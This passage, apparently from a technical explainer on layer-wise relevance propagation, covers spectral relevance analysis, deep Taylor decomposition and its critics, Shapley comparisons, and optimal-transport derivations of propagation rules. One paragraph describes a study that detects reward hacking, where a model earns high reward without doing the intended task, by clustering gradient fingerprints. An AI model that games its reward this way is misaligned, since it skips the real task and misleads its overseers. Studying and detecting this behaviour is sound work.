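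Relevance patching and attribution patching, which both approximate activation patching, were compared with it on 100 pairs of prompts. The first prompt in a pair was a text such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the park. Ben gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The second swapped the roles of the two names. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, which has about 770 million parameters, the correlation with the results of activation patching was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching.

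Relevance patching also did better on the other seven models, which ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream (the token vectors that pass from layer to layer). These results are stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap because they come from a comparison with actual interventions. However, all the prompts came from a few templates for a single task. In a separate experiment on subject–verb agreement in the 70-million-parameter model, relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

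Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also cite work that shrinks language models or isolates circuits in them by using LRP to prune components with little relevance. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies LRP while a model that processes both images and text is generating its answer, and uses the relevance of individual tokens to reduce hallucinations.

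## How spectral relevance analysis groups heatmaps

LRP produces one heatmap per prediction, so a class with 1,000 images yields 1,000 heatmaps. SpRAy groups these heatmaps by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from their similarities.

Lapuschkin and colleagues analyse one class at a time:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and normalise them.
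3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, i.e. the heatmaps most similar to it. The weights of the links form a matrix W, in which wᵢⱼ is zero if heatmaps i and j have no link.
4. Form the graph Laplacian L = D − W. The matrix D has each heatmap's total link weight on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
5. Compute the smallest eigenvalues of L and look for an eigengap, a jump between successive eigenvalues that suggests how many clusters there are.
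6. Use the eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a cluster.
7. Inspect images and heatmaps from each cluster.
8. Optionally, draw a two-dimensional map that places similar heatmaps close together.

For their 2019 analysis of photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each heatmap into a 20 by 20 grid and added up the relevance in each cell, which gave 400 numbers per heatmap. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave qualitatively the same results. The researchers then linked two heatmaps if either was among the other's k = log n nearest neighbours, where n is the number of heatmaps, and gave every link a weight of 1. For a class with 400 images, k was about six.

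They also used a normalised version of the Laplacian,

L_sym = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix.

### A case with four heatmaps

The following heatmaps have four cells each. The relevance is at the top of the image in the first two and at the bottom in the other two.

| Heatmap | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
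| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Heatmaps 1 and 2 are 0.14 apart, and so are heatmaps 3 and 4. All other pairs are at least 1.12 apart. Since log 4 is about 1.4, each heatmap gets one neighbour, which leaves two separate pairs joined by links of weight 1. The Laplacian is

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
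| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per heatmap, that L multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. L multiplies (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) by 0, and it multiplies (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) by 2. The four eigenvalues are therefore 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean that the heatmaps form two clusters.

Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, proves that the number of zero eigenvalues always equals the number of separate groups. For any list of numbers u,

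uᵀLu = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)²

If u is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, the left side is zero. No weight is negative, so every term on the right must also be zero, which means that linked heatmaps have the same number in u. The numbers can differ only between groups that have no links to each other, so there is exactly one independent eigenvector per group.

Real heatmaps rarely form completely separate groups. The next table shows what happens to the eigenvalues when heatmaps 2 and 3 also have a link:

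| Weight of the link between the pairs | Eigenvalues of L | Gap after the second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.095, 2, 2.105 | 1.905 |
| 1 | 0, 0.586, 2, 3.414 | 1.414 |

With a weight of 0.1, only one eigenvalue is exactly zero, because the graph is now connected. But the second is close to zero, and the jump to the third still indicates two clusters. With a weight of 1, the gap between the second and third eigenvalues and the gap between the third and fourth are both 1.414, so the eigenvalues no longer indicate two clusters.

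Lapuschkin and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with points drawn from four normal distributions, centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. When the standard deviation is 0.2, the four smallest eigenvalues are exactly zero. At 0.4 they are no longer all zero, but the eigengap still clearly indicates four groups. At 0.8 the distributions overlap so much that no clear eigengap remains. A missing eigengap is therefore weak evidence that a model has only one strategy, since it may have several that overlap.

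For the four heatmaps with a link of 0.1, the normalised Laplacian has the eigenvalues 0, 0.091, 1.909 and 2. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2 however many links there are, so classes of different sizes can be compared. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this to rank 20 classes by their second eigenvalue and examined those with low values more closely.

The eigenvectors show which heatmap belongs to which cluster. With the weak link, the first eigenvector of L has the same entry for every heatmap and the second is (1, 0.90, −0.90, −1), so the signs of its entries separate the two pairs. In general, von Luxburg keeps as many eigenvectors as there are clusters and represents each heatmap by its entries in them, which form the spectral embedding. An ordinary method such as k-means then divides the embedded heatmaps into clusters.

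The 2019 preprint mentions all n eigenvectors at this step, but a program should keep only the first few. With all n unit-length eigenvectors as coordinates, every two heatmaps would be equally far apart, so k-means would have no basis for grouping them.

t-SNE usually produces the map in the last step by arranging points on a plane so that similar items are close together. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave t-SNE distances derived from W, with unlinked heatmaps very far apart. Samek and colleagues mention that such a map can also replace the clustering.

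### Why heatmaps and not images

Clustering the images themselves groups them by appearance, including colours and composition that the model may ignore. A source tag covers few pixels, so it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominates the heatmaps if the model relies on it. In the 2019 study, the horse photographs formed a single cloud, while the Fisher vector SVM's heatmaps for them split into several clusters. The heatmaps of a convolutional network, which did not use the tag, also formed a single cloud. The SVM's clusters therefore came from the model and not just from the dataset.

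Clustering the heatmaps can also put images that look different into the same group. In video game recordings, the frames split into many small clusters as the screen changed, but their heatmaps formed a few larger clusters that matched phases of play.

Adding up relevance over regions or groups of images is a simpler way to summarise many heatmaps, but the user has to choose them beforehand. This works for known objects, such as the ball and the paddle in a game. SpRAy doesn't require these choices, so it is more suitable for finding a shortcut that nobody suspects.

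### What a cluster means

A cluster found by SpRAy may reflect a strategy the model uses, but a person has to identify the strategy and judge whether it is legitimate. This involves looking at the images and heatmaps, forming a hypothesis about what these have in common, and testing it on the model. One test is to remove the suspected feature from images that contain it, add it to images that lack it, and check whether the score changes.

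This work cannot be skipped, because a cluster may contain good examples of a class that happen to resemble each other. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) found this in the ImageNet class "swimming trunks" in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. The two most distinct clusters contained valid examples, and the suspicious one, which showed male upper bodies, was the third most distinct. Samek and colleagues also warn that a correct strategy and a wrong one can produce the same explanation. The two then end up in the same cluster, and no setting of the clustering algorithm can separate them.

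A language model can do some of the naming. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) looks for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. Instead of heatmaps, the method clusters "fingerprints" computed from gradients. A strong language model then judges each cluster, in place of the expert, from the 16 examples that fit it best. Its judgements consistently distinguished the two clusters but did not match the ground truth perfectly, even with GPT-5.3, so automatic naming still needs checking.

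### What the settings decide

Shrinking a heatmap removes detail but keeps position. Suppose a watermark dominates two heatmaps and all its relevance falls into one cell of the grid. If the watermark is in the same cell in both, the shrunken heatmaps are identical. If it is in different cells, even adjacent ones, the distance between the heatmaps is as large as for two unrelated shortcuts. A shortcut in a fixed place is therefore easier to find than one that moves.

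The source tag on the horse photographs was usually in the lower left corner, which suited spectral relevance analysis. The method still produced two clusters, one for portrait and one for landscape photographs, so an analyst who treated each cluster as a separate strategy would have counted the same strategy twice.

Samek and colleagues recommend blurring the heatmaps before clustering to handle small shifts in an object's position, because blurring makes neighbouring positions more alike. For larger shifts, Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest clustering the Fourier transforms of the heatmaps, though they did not test this. The strengths of the frequencies in an image stay nearly the same when a pattern moves, so this method could group heatmaps that mark the same object in different places.

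In medicine, researchers can align the images instead. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) warps three-dimensional heatmaps of brain scans to a standard template, so that each position corresponds to the same part of the brain in every patient. The researchers then reduce the resolution to 2 mm, cluster the heatmaps, and average them within each cluster. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) follows a similar procedure but also clusters the scans. An average heatmap is quick to read, but it can hide differences within a cluster, so it works best when the scans are well aligned.

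Normalisation matters because the relevance scores in a heatmap add up to the model's output. If two images have the same pattern of relevance but outputs of 2 and 10, the second heatmap has values five times as large. Without normalisation, SpRAy would partly group predictions by how confident the model was. Adding up relevance across the colour channels, which is usual when drawing a heatmap, can remove important information. In an experiment with coloured digits, Anders and colleagues kept the channels separate because the planted shortcut was a colour.

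The number of neighbours limits how small a separate cluster can be. With six neighbours per heatmap, a group of fewer than seven always has links to the outside, because each member has at most five others in the group to link to. A shortcut that affects only five images may still show up on a map, but it cannot produce a zero eigenvalue of its own. Fewer neighbours would allow smaller clusters but might also split a single strategy across several clusters. Von Luxburg knew of no theoretical results on how the choice of graph affects the clusters.

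The weights of the links are another choice. Besides equal weights, Lapuschkin and colleagues tried weights based on Euclidean distance and got very similar clusters. Delzer and Bender suggest a Gaussian kernel,

wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the heatmaps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They also point out that the 2019 paper never explains why it uses spectral clustering. One possible reason is that spectral clustering can find elongated or curved clusters, which k-means tends to cut into pieces when it works directly on the heatmaps. For gradient fingerprints, the choice mattered little. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* compares five types of clustering, including spectral clustering, and finds only modest differences.

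If there is no clear eigengap, the user has to choose the number of clusters. Too few can hide a rare shortcut inside a large cluster, and too many can split a single strategy across several clusters. Trying several numbers and comparing the results is safer than relying on a single number.

The clusters also depend on the explanation method. Samek and colleagues note that SpRAy can work with any method that produces a heatmap, such as occlusion or integrated gradients. With LRP, the clusters depend on the propagation rules too. Of the two brain-scan studies, the one that aligns its heatmaps uses the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions. Strategies that differ only in the evidence against a class would be hard to tell apart in such heatmaps.

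The 2019 comparison of the SVM and the convolutional network has a related weakness. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the epsilon and flat rules for the SVM but the alpha-beta rule for the network. The flat rule makes the SVM's heatmaps coarser and more likely to overlap, so some of the difference in how clearly the two sets of heatmaps cluster may come from the rules.

### Ranking a thousand classes

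Reading the eigenvalues by eye is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to datasets of this size. They compute both the clusters and the two-dimensional map from the spectral embedding, whereas the 2019 version drew the map from W. As a result, the groups on the map correspond closely to the assigned clusters. They draw the map with t-SNE or a similar method called UMAP.

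They also replace the visual inspection of eigenvalues with a separability score, which they base on Fisher discriminant analysis. This method looks for directions in which the clusters are far apart compared with their width. It uses two matrices:

S_within = Σₖ Σ_(x in cluster k) (x − μₖ)(x − μₖ)ᵀ

S_between = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

Here x is a heatmap's position in the spectral embedding, μₖ is the centre of cluster k, and μ is the centre of all the heatmaps. In the four-heatmap example, the between-cluster to within-cluster ratio along the second eigenvector is about 200 when the link between the pairs has a weight of 0.1 and about 3 when the weight is 1.

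Anders and colleagues calculate the score for several clusterings of the same class and take the average, τ. A class whose heatmaps separate well gets a high τ whether they are divided into two clusters or 32, so the ranking doesn't depend on one choice of cluster number. To find the cluster responsible for a high τ, they leave out one cluster at a time and repeat the calculation. The cluster whose removal lowers the score most is the first to inspect.

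An analyst can use the ranking to decide where to start, but a shortcut can be absent when τ is high or present when it is low. Anders and colleagues manually checked ImageNet classes and found suspicious features even among the 20 classes with the lowest scores.

### Hidden layers and concepts

SpRAy can also cluster relevance scores from a hidden layer. Delzer and Bender explain that this helps when two features overlap in the image, such as a background texture and a colour cast. A heatmap highlights the same pixels for both, but deeper layers often represent them in different channels (sets of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions).

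An input heatmap can hide contributions that cancel out. In the small network f = 2h₁ − h₂ from the explanation of the propagation rules, x₁ had a relevance of 0 under the basic rule only because it received 2 through h₁ and −2 through h₂. An input whose first feature played no part could have the same heatmap, but the relevance scores of the hidden units, 6 for h₁ and −1 for h₂, would reveal the difference.

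The layer at which clusters separate best varies by class. Anders and colleagues compared separability at the input and at several layers of VGG-16. The scores for "laptop" and "mountain bike" were highest at the input, where the most distinct clusters contained near-identical product pictures and images with a grey border and a watermark. The score for "swimming trunks" was highest at layer 4. Checking only the input or only one deep layer could therefore miss a shortcut.

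Hidden relevance is harder to inspect because it has no direct meaning as an image. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) partly solves this problem. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) extends LRP with conditions that restrict the backward pass to chosen parts of the network:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = δⱼ · (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The factor δⱼ is 1 if neuron j meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. In layers without a condition, it is always 1. A user who selects a single channel gets a heatmap of the relevance that passed through that channel. In the small network, the heatmap for h₁ is (2, 4) and the one for h₂ is (−2, 1). They add up to the ordinary heatmap, (0, 5).

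Delzer and Bender list CRP as an alternative to LRP in the first step of SpRAy. An analyst could then cluster the heatmaps for one concept, for example to see whether a channel that responds to text reacts to watermarks or to shop signs. The analyst could also add up each channel's relevance over all positions and cluster the totals, which would group images with the same shortcut wherever it appears. Both options work best if each channel represents one concept. The paper on CRP assumes this for simplicity, but a channel can respond to several unrelated patterns, and a concept can be spread over several channels.

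*Cluster Paths* (2025) clusters a network's learned representations instead of relevance. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs with a coloured patch, usually red for cats and blue for dogs. The resulting groups split almost entirely by patch colour. This approach needs no propagation rules, but a network can represent a feature without using it for the prediction. Relevance scores are meant to leave out such unused features, so if the scores are faithful, clustering them shows more directly which strategy the model uses.

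## Evidence from mathematics: what the rules guarantee

SpRAy can only be as faithful as the relevance scores it clusters. Some properties of these scores can be proved from the propagation rules, while others are supported only by arguments that make a rule plausible.

Conservation can be proved, because every neuron passes on exactly the relevance it received, except for what the biases and the constant ε absorb. The share they absorb can be large. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) explained VGG-16's predictions for 200 photographs, counting each bias as an extra input with the value 1. The total relevance then matched the output up to rounding error, but under the basic rule the biases received 92% of the output on average, leaving 8% for all the pixels. With α = 1 and β = 0, the biases received 16%.

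More than one heatmap can satisfy conservation, even when negative scores are banned. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes two that meet both conditions for any model with a positive output. One gives every pixel an equal share of f(x), and the other assigns all of f(x) to the first pixel. The paper concludes that listing all the properties a meaningful heatmap needs is impossible in practice, and that the unlisted ones must come from the choice of algorithm.

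### When LRP equals gradient times input

The basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in ReLU networks. To see why, let cⱼ = Rⱼ / aⱼ be the relevance of neuron j per unit of activation. An active ReLU neuron has aⱼ = zⱼ, so the basic rule becomes

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ

where j runs over the active neurons. Dividing by aᵢ leaves

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ

Backpropagation uses the same formula to compute the slope of the output with respect to each activation. Both calculations start with the value 1 at the output neuron, so cᵢ is the slope and Rᵢ is the activation times the slope.

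The derivation covers max-pooling if the backward pass gives all the relevance to the largest activation, because that activation passes through with a weight of 1. The match does not hold if the program treats max-pooling as average pooling, as Montavon's tutorial does. Gibaru and Nyiri prove the match for networks of linear, ReLU and max-pooling neurons, except at inputs where a neuron is exactly at its switching point.

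A single neuron shows how biases enter. For f = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + b) and the input (3, 1), the output is 5 without a bias and 8 with b = 3. The two inputs get the following scores:

| Method | b = 0 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 and −1 | 6 and −1 |
| Basic rule, bias in the denominator | 6 and −1 | 6 and −1 |
| Basic rule, bias left out of the denominator | 6 and −1 | 9.6 and −1.6 |
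| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 5 and 0 | 8 and 0 |

Sarpong and Commey list the match only for networks without biases, but the second row shows that it also holds when the denominator includes a bias. The scores then add up to 5 instead of 8. Leaving the bias out of the denominator restores conservation but breaks the match, so in a network with biases the scores can generally have only one of the two properties.

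The last row differs even without a bias. With these settings, the alpha-beta rule replaces the slope of an active ReLU, which is 1, with the neuron's sum divided by the sum of its positive terms, here 5/6. The basic rule also stops matching gradient times input when the activation functions are smooth. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image network with GELU activations and layer normalisation, Gibaru and Nyiri found a rank correlation of only 0.12 between the two.

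The match between LRP and gradient times input also fails at the products in an LSTM. Gradient times input doubles the total relevance there, so any rule that conserves relevance at a gate must give a different result.

Where the match holds, the basic rule has the same weaknesses as the gradient. In the small network f = 2h₁ − h₂ from the explanation of the propagation rules, h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) switches on at the input (0.5, 2), where the output is 5. The basic rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of about 1 and 4 just before that point and about 0 and 5 just after it, although the output hardly changes. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives 1 and 4 on both sides.

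Gibaru and Nyiri observed a similar difference on VGG-16. They added weak noise to 40 photographs, which switched only 176 of 13.6 million ReLU neurons on or off. The noise changed the basic rule's heatmaps by 1.5% and the alpha-beta rule's by 0.06%. It also changed which activation was largest in 2,785 max-pooling neighbourhoods. This can make the scores jump under any rule that gives all the relevance to the largest activation.

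### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues had chosen their propagation rules mainly by heuristics. Montavon and colleagues wanted to derive such rules from a principle, and they started from the first-order Taylor expansion that LRP also uses for Gaussian kernels. It multiplies slopes by the distance from a root point x̃, an input for which the output is zero and which ideally resembles x but lacks the object. For a picture of a building, it could be the same picture with the building blurred out. Finding such a point for a whole network takes a slow search that may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this search with many easy ones, one per neuron:

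1. Write the relevance of neuron j as a function of the activations below it. This function is the relevance model: Rⱼ = cⱼ · max(0, Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ). The factor cⱼ stands for everything that happens in the layers above, and the method treats it as a positive constant.
2. Start at the actual activations and move in some direction v until the neuron's sum reaches zero. This is the root point.
3. Calculate the first-order terms of the expansion around the root point.

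The result is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ · Rⱼ

The constant cⱼ has dropped out, so nobody needs to know its value. Each direction v produces a propagation rule. For h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), the input (1, 2) and a relevance of 1, three directions give three different rules:

| Direction | Root point | x₁ gets | x₂ gets | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the origin | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | Basic |
| To the nearest root | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94 | 0.06 | W-squared |
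| Lower only the inputs with positive weights | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 0 | Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 |

Montavon and colleagues use the direction in the last row for the hidden layers. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so they want a root point without negative values. If the inputs with positive weights shrink all the way to zero, only negative contributions remain. The sum must therefore reach zero somewhere along the way, provided that the bias is not positive. Inserting vᵢ = aᵢ for positive weights and vᵢ = 0 for the others gives

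Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ

This positive-weights rule is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

The proofs in the 2015 paper cover a network that sums the outputs of one layer of ReLU neurons and has no positive biases. For this network, the w-squared, positive-weights and zᴮ-rules conserve relevance and never produce a negative score. Ruling out negative scores assumes that no pixel can count against the class.

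The argument is looser for deeper networks. If the layer above uses the positive-weights rule, a neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor that depends on the rest of the network. Montavon and colleagues argue that this factor changes only weakly with the activations, and they treat it as constant. As an alternative, they trained a separate model to predict the relevance on handwritten digits and obtained heatmaps of similar quality. The proofs do not cover CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, the kind of deep networks that made the method attractive. Both have positive biases, which the theory does not allow, so the researchers treated these as additional neurons that could absorb relevance. They also skipped the normalisation layers.

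### The objection to deep Taylor decomposition

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory does not justify later researchers' trust in it. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of its input space, and the gradient changes from one region to the next. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Otherwise, its error has no general limit.

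Their first result is that working layer by layer never makes the region from which a root point may come larger than the network's own linear region around the activations in question. Ruling out positive biases does not make the origin a valid root point either. If every bias is −1, the network's output and gradient are both zero at the origin, whereas an input with a positive output normally has a non-zero gradient and so belongs to another region.

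Next, they consider root points that stay the same throughout a region. In that case, the whole recursion collapses to

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. With the root at zero and no relevance there, this is gradient times input, the kind of explanation that deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on.

The remaining possibility is that the root point moves with the input. The formula then contains an extra term, the rate at which the root point moves, which the theory does not restrict. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation.

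An example with a single neuron makes this plausible. Suppose we want to give both inputs of h₂ a score of 0.5, although x₂ lowers the neuron's sum. Dividing each desired score by its weight gives the direction v = (0.25, −1), and subtracting v from the input gives the root point (0.75, 3). The sum there is 2 · 0.75 − 0.5 · 3 = 0, and the first-order terms are 0.5 and 0.5, as desired. The same method works for any scores that add up to the neuron's relevance, as long as no weight is zero. This root point would still be allowed if root points were limited to non-negative values.

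Smooth activation functions would remove the boundaries between regions, but Sixt and Landgraf show that a network with n layers would then involve derivatives of order n. It is unclear how these derivatives behave.

Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the root points of the usual rules lie, using an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons and 1,000 random inputs. Every rule they tested produced some root points with a different gradient from the input, and therefore in a different region. Some root points had the same network output as the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output. One small random network is enough to refute a general claim, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained networks. They expect the problem to be worse in deep networks, where the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

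The 2015 paper contains part of a possible reply. It describes the factor cⱼ as approximately constant and does not claim to expand a deep network exactly, so deep Taylor decomposition can be read as an exact treatment of an approximate relevance model. This reading answers the charge of inconsistency better than the charge of arbitrariness. There is still no bound on the approximation error and no principle for choosing one direction v over another.

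The objection is to the justification of the rules. A rule with a weak derivation can still give faithful heatmaps, but experiments have to show that it does.

### Ignored features and equivalent networks

Another way to judge an explanation method is to test it against properties any good one should have. Sarpong and Commey collect such axioms from game theory and machine learning. Two are easy to test on LRP: a feature that has no influence on the function should get a score of zero, and two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation.

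Consider a network with three hidden neurons,

f = h₁ − 0.5h₂ + h₃, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁) and h₃ = ReLU(x₂)

The first two terms always cancel, so this network computes the same function as f = ReLU(x₂), which ignores x₁. For the input (1, 2), both have an output of 2, but most rules explain them differently:

| Rule | Three hidden neurons | ReLU(x₂) as hidden neuron h₃ |
|---|---|---|
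| Basic | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | −0.11 and 0.89 | 0 and 0.89 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 0.18 and 1.82 | 0 and 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.67 and 1.33 | 0 and 2 |

The basic rule passes both tests because the gradient depends on the function, not on how the network computes it. The other rules fail both. The flat rule can fail the first test more plainly, since it gives relevance to an input whose weights are all zero.

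The score of 0.67 is defensible as a description of the computation, since x₁ does activate two neurons. But it would mislead someone who wants to know whether a source tag influences a prediction. The steadiness that makes the gamma and alpha-beta rules attractive in deep networks therefore comes with a risk of assigning relevance to inputs that have no effect on the prediction.

The basic rule fails a different axiom, which requires a feature to get a non-zero score if an input differs from a reference input only in that feature and the outputs differ too. The function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the hidden neuron is off and gets no relevance. If the bias is treated as a separate input, the basic, gamma and alpha-beta rules all assign the entire output to it. The feature x then gets a score of zero, although the output is 1 at x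 = 2 and 0 at x = 0.

Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements. Failing an axiom is therefore no reason to reject a method outright, but it does indicate which mistakes to expect.

### Comparison with Shapley values

Shapley values have the strongest claim to being correct, because they are the only scores that satisfy four axioms together. The axioms require that the scores add up to the total to be explained, that interchangeable features get equal scores, that features the model ignores get zero, and that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. Sixt and Landgraf point out that no comparable set of axioms leads to a unique result for deep Taylor decomposition.

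In the example with three hidden neurons, the Shapley values are 0 and 2 for both networks if an absent feature has the value zero. These values depend on how absence is defined, and the axioms do not define it. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). If both features are zero when absent, each gets 1/2. If absent features instead take their values from the reference input (1, 0), only the second feature differs from its reference value, so it gets the full 1.

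The same calculation applies to a gate and a signal in an LSTM. If the reference sets both to zero, the Shapley values correspond to the half-each rule. If it sets only the signal to zero and keeps the gate at its actual value, they correspond to the signal-takes-all rule. Choosing between the two rules therefore means choosing a reference to compare the prediction with, and the Shapley axioms do not determine that choice.

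Treating a feature as absent also causes difficulty when features are correlated. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, calculating the Shapley values requires the model's output for inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. Averaging over realistic values of the missing feature avoids this but changes the scores. Calculating exact Shapley values also requires the model's output for every subset of features, which is generally impractical for more than about 20 features, whereas LRP requires one backward pass.

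### A derivation from optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving a quantity from one distribution to another at the lowest cost. In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri used it to derive propagation rules without a Taylor expansion. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections and require it to be conserved.

Many flows satisfy this constraint. To select one, the method takes a reference from the forward pass, such as the positive contributions to each neuron. The reference determines the proportions qᵢⱼ in which neuron j should divide its relevance. The method then looks for the flow that minimises

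Σⱼ nⱼ Σᵢ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

where nⱼ is the amount of relevance that neuron j passes on and pᵢⱼ is the share that goes to neuron i. This quantity, a relative entropy, is zero if the shares match the reference and positive if they do not. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that exactly one flow minimises it:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = qᵢⱼ · Rⱼ

Using the positive contributions as the reference gives the positive-weights rule. A weighted mixture of positive and negative contributions gives the alpha-beta rule, and the signed contributions give the basic rule. Signed references need an extended version of the entropy, because negative shares are not probabilities.

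The minimum is always zero, so the flow matches the reference exactly while still satisfying conservation. Under the theorem, choosing a rule therefore means choosing a reference, much as it means choosing a root point in deep Taylor decomposition. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem neither determines which reference to use nor guarantees faithfulness. It covers both the positive-weights rule and the basic rule, but in their deletion test on VGG-16 the positive-weights rule scored 0.43, while the basic rule scored 0.05, barely better than a random heatmap.

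The derivation does give conservation a stronger justification, because it needs no root points and no limits on the biases. It also covers networks with skip connections or with parts that switch on and off abruptly. The derivation leads to a correction of the alpha-beta rule as well. The original rule creates or destroys relevance at neurons whose contributions all have the same sign. The corrected rule divides the relevance of such a neuron in proportion to its contributions, whatever the values of α and β.

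In the small network f = 2h₁ − h₂ with the input (1, 2), the correction reduces the total for α = 2 and β = 1 from 15 to 5, which equals the output. But exact conservation does not prevent exaggerated scores. The individual scores are −6.67 and 11.67, while the Shapley values are 0.5 and 4.5. The correction matters more in ConvNeXt-Tiny. Without it, the positive-weights rule lost 45% of the output in the median image because some sums had only negative contributions, and with it the rule lost nothing.

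Gibaru and Nyiri also propose a new rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which compares the amounts on individual connections instead of the proportions at each neuron. Matching the reference can then conflict with conserving relevance, so an iterative algorithm finds the best compromise. The result depends on arbitrary details of the network, such as how its neurons are scaled, even when the function it computes stays the same. In one example with an output of 5, the new rule sends 3.33 through the first of two hidden neurons. Multiplying that neuron's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 raises this amount to 4.29, while the positive-weights rule sends 4 in both cases. On VGG-16, the new rule did worse than the positive-weights rule in the deletion test and took 22 seconds per image instead of 0.16.

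## Evidence from tasks where the right explanation is known

The mathematics does not determine which propagation rule to use, so researchers also test the rules on tasks where they know the right explanation. They build a dataset in which only certain inputs determine the answer, train a model to solve the task, and check whether the rule assigns the relevance to those inputs. This test does not require changing the model or its inputs.

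This design, like drawing boxes around objects in photographs, is unreliable if the network solves the task in a way that nobody intended. Simple tasks reduce this risk, but their results are weaker evidence about the large models that people want to explain.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

The case for the signal-takes-all rule in LSTMs rests partly on an arithmetic test that Arras and colleagues published in 2019. Each step of a sequence has two slots. At two random steps, the number is in the first slot, and these are the two numbers that count. At every other step it is in the second slot, and the network should ignore it. In the subtraction task, the correct output is the first relevant number minus the second, which is 0.4 in this example:

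| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First slot | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second slot | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Correct relevance | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs for addition and 50 for subtraction, each with a hidden layer of just one unit. The training sequences had 4 to 10 steps and the 2,500 test sequences had 13 or 14. All the networks solved their task almost perfectly. The table shows the average results for subtraction:

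| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| LRP, half each | 7.7% | −28.9% | 42.3% |
| LRP, absolute-value proportional | 1.2% | −23.0% | 15.1% |
| LRP, proportional | 3.1% | −8.4% | 15.0% |
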